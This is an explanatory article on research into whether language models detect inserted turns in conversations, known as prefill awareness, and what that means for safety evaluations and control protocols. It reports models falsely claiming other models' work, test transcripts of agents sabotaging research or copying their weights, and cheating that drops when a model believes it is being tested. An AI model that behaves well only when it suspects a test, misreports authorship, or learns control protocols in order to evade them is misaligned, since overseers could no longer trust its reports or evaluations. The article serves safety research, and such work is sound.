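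GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim software repairs as their own when the repairs had succeeded. Gemini claimed a successful repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6, however, denied making most of its own successful repairs.

A step's success is also a bad clue to whether the model wrote it, because models misjudge their own ability. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick tests in which recent models underestimated their capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same capability score as the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did. A model that underestimates itself might disown a correct step it wrote because the step seems beyond its ability.

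The testing software provided another clue by adding tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved transcripts. The viewer that researchers use did not show these tags, but the tested models could read them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written a message. Wang and colleagues report that Opus's attribution rate on chats was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. Operators who shorten or reformat a model's reasoning could leave similar traces, which might make the model treat its own work as someone else's.

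### Finding the odd turn in a conversation

The transcripts differed in length, format and success as well as authorship. To compare models more fairly, the researchers made 14 versions of each of 198 existing conversations. They left some versions unchanged and replaced one assistant turn in the others, usually with text from another model. Fourteen models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a given turn was to have a different source from the rest.

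Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it would rate a random replaced turn above a random original one about 80% of the time. AUROC covers every alarm threshold, so it can make a detector look more useful than it would be at the strict thresholds a defence needs. The average ratings of replaced and original turns differed by 1.2 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that allows 1% false alarms would catch only about 13% of the replaced turns.

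The test also doesn't measure whether a model recognises its own words, because the original turns came from public datasets. A model can find the replaced turn by comparing it with the others, as it could if two people had written the text. Six of the tested models had written some of the replacement turns, but each tested model detected replacements from different sources about equally well, so models apparently didn't treat their own writing differently.

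Wang and colleagues also asked models to pick out the foreign sentences within a turn, and the ranking almost reversed. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.117 out of 1, while GPT-4o mini, which had been worse than chance at rating whole turns, scored 0.545. The researchers infer that detecting an insertion and locating it are different abilities. The scoring may explain part of the reversal, because it counts every sentence of a fully replaced turn as foreign. In one such turn of 13 sentences, Claude Sonnet 4 named only the most suspicious one, and its correct answer scored about 0.14. Naming all 13 would have scored 1.

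Models almost never mentioned the replacements unless the researchers asked. When told simply to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever referred to tampering, each in fewer than 1% of its replies. One conversation about a Holocaust denier contained an irrelevant turn about a programming tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 when asked, but ignored the turn when continuing the conversation. In another conversation, it adopted the formal style of a turn that it had separately rated as suspicious.

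*Prefill awareness*, a blog post by four members of the team, including Africa and Souly, calls models' ability to detect inserted text inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous. The team's later paper calls it "substantial" in frontier models. Both descriptions fit the data, but the blog post's is closer to how the ability would perform as a defence, because an intruder won't prompt the model to look for inserted text.

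### The cost to safety evaluations

Better detection would also make some safety tests less reliable. Evaluators use prefilled text to put a model in situations that rarely arise naturally. In one test, Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts of agents doing things like sabotaging research or copying their own weights to an outside computer. They cut off each transcript partway through the misconduct and had the tested model write the next turn. A safe model should stop, and ideally admit that the earlier actions were wrong.

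If a model recognises that someone else wrote the transcript, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat misconduct it had begun itself. Suppose a model stops in 90 of 100 trials, including all 88 in which it recognises the prefill. It then stopped in only 2 of the 12 trials where it believed the misconduct was its own, or about 17%. A model that scores 90% could therefore still usually continue misconduct it believes is its own.

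Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 88% of these trials, but the test does not measure false positives. Measuring them would require transcripts of serious misconduct by Opus itself, which are hard to obtain. A model that answered "not me" to all bad behaviour would score 100% without recognising anything. The 88% is therefore an upper limit on how often Opus recognised that a transcript was not its own, and the true figure could be much lower.

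The same problem affects control protocols, which limit the harm an untrusted model could do, sometimes by editing or replacing its output. A model that noticed the edits could learn how the protocol works. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers measure prefill awareness before release, report detection and resistance separately, and make prefills more realistic. Imitating a model's ordinary replies would help attackers hide their insertions as much as it would help evaluators. Training a model to detect injected reasoning would also train it to recognise these tests.

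Newer system cards, the reports developers publish about their models, cover related questions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. This finding is about resistance rather than detection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists a section on self-recognition bias but none on prefill awareness.

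Later reports measure whether models recognise tests in general, which they might do without noticing a prefill. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that the belief that it was in a test influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how this changed the model's behaviour. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. If a model that notices a prefill also concludes that it is in a test,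 a successful authorship check could change its behaviour in a similar way.
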